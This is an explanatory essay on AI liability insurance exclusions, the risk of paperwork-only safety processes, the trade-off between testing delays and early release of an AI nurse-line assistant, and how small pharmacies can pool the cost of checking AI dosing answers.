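Insurers are adding AI exclusions to general liability policies. Many businesses have assumed that these policies cover injuries from AI because the wording doesn't mention it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's descriptions of them. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. Another excludes injury and damage under the part of a policy that covers products and finished work, and the third excludes only advertising injury.

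Insurers worry that one mistake by an AI system can produce many claims. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a vision system that passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Insurers also have few past losses on which to base their prices.

The exclusions could apply widely because an injury only has to arise out of generative AI. An employer might use AI to investigate an accident, follow its incomplete advice, and lose insurance cover when another worker is hurt. This example comes from *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), which draws on a paper whose co-author sells AI investigation software.

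The headline overstates what anyone has counted. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 4,078 state filing records by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. These records don't show how many policies contain an exclusion, because an insurer with permission to use one may not add it to every policy. A lawyer told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers use the exclusions until customers renewed. The insurance marketplace that counted the filings found no standard replacement cover that state regulators had approved.

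The insurance industry is divided over AI exclusions. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Chubb's chief executive thinks insurers can handle AI liability as they handled earlier new risks (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*), but Chubb was among the insurers that had filed exclusions by April.

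When insurance excludes injuries caused by AI, a large company has to pay for them itself, which could encourage it to prevent them. This works less well for a small company. A pharmacy with $1 million in assets can't pay a $12 million claim, so its owner risks only the $1 million, and the injured family may get little. Affordable insurance would protect the family better, especially if the insurer required a dose check and charged more without one. Every company that deploys AI should therefore ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers injuries from the system, and treat coverage as uncertain if the insurer doesn't answer.

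### When paperwork replaces safety

Under this design, a company could complete every form and remain dangerous. Boeing had a similar problem. In February 2024, an expert panel convened by the FAA reported that Boeing's safety management procedures followed international and American frameworks, but were complex and kept changing, which confused employees. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety culture.

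A company can reduce this danger by checking whether its safety work changes decisions. If the pharmacist with authority to stop a release has reviewed 40 of them and never delayed or narrowed one, either the product team is excellent or the review is a formality. The chain could find out which by planting a known fault in a test version and seeing whether anyone stops it. The process should also be short enough for people to use, because one tested limit on doses protects customers more than a long policy on responsible AI.

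No process works if the company's directors don't want it to. A chief executive can appoint a compliant pharmacist or set a generous limit. Even a company with a good process therefore needs regulators, courts and outside auditors.

### When caution costs lives

Delay can also kill people. On the nurse line, the assistant was expected to harm 0.6 callers a year, compared with three for nurses alone. If that estimate is right, delaying the assistant by three months for testing would result in 0.6 additional serious harms.

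But the estimate may be wrong. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the assistant misses 30 percent of emergencies rather than the estimated 2 percent. At that rate, it would harm nine callers a year, six more than nurses alone would.

| Choice (invented figures) | Expected extra serious harms |
|---|---|
| Test for three months first | 0.48 |
| Release now and discover a bad assistant after a year | 1.2 |
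| Release now and discover a bad assistant after three months | 0.3 |

Releasing now is better than testing first if the insurer would notice the problem within three months, but worse if it would take a year. Good monitoring can therefore justify an earlier release. Better still, the insurer could get some of the evidence without exposing every caller by running the assistant silently beside the nurses or limiting it to quiet shifts.

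The person who can stop a release should have to estimate the harm from stopping it as well as the harm from going ahead. Otherwise, they will tend to say no, because they will be blamed for every injury the product causes but not for the injuries it would have prevented. A company should also be slower to withdraw a product that people already depend on than to delay a new one, unless it can offer them an equally safe alternative.

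### What a small deployer can do

An independent pharmacy can't employ a safety team. If its customers ask 10,000 dosing questions a year and one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, it will see a dangerous answer about once a decade, so it would learn almost nothing from its own records, even if they were perfect.

Small companies can share the work. If 500 pharmacies pool their records, they will have about 50 dangerous answers a year to study. A $100,000 test would cost each of them $200, and their trade association could negotiate with the supplier. Each pharmacy would still need to name someone responsible for the assistant, write down its permitted uses, keep a record of problems and know how to switch it off. This would require a few pages of documentation and perhaps an hour of work a month.

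The Digital Omnibus lets smaller providers of high-risk systems use a simplified form for their technical documents, although they must still meet the same level of protection. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real". The criticism has some force where companies have to prepare for standards that don't yet exist.

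A small company can reasonably do less paperwork than a large one, but it shouldn't expose its customers to a higher risk of poisoning. A wrong answer about a child's dose is as dangerous in a village pharmacy as in a national chain. If a pharmacy can't get evidence that an assistant gives safe doses, even by sharing the cost, it can still use AI to manage stock and appointments and leave questions about doses to the pharmacist.
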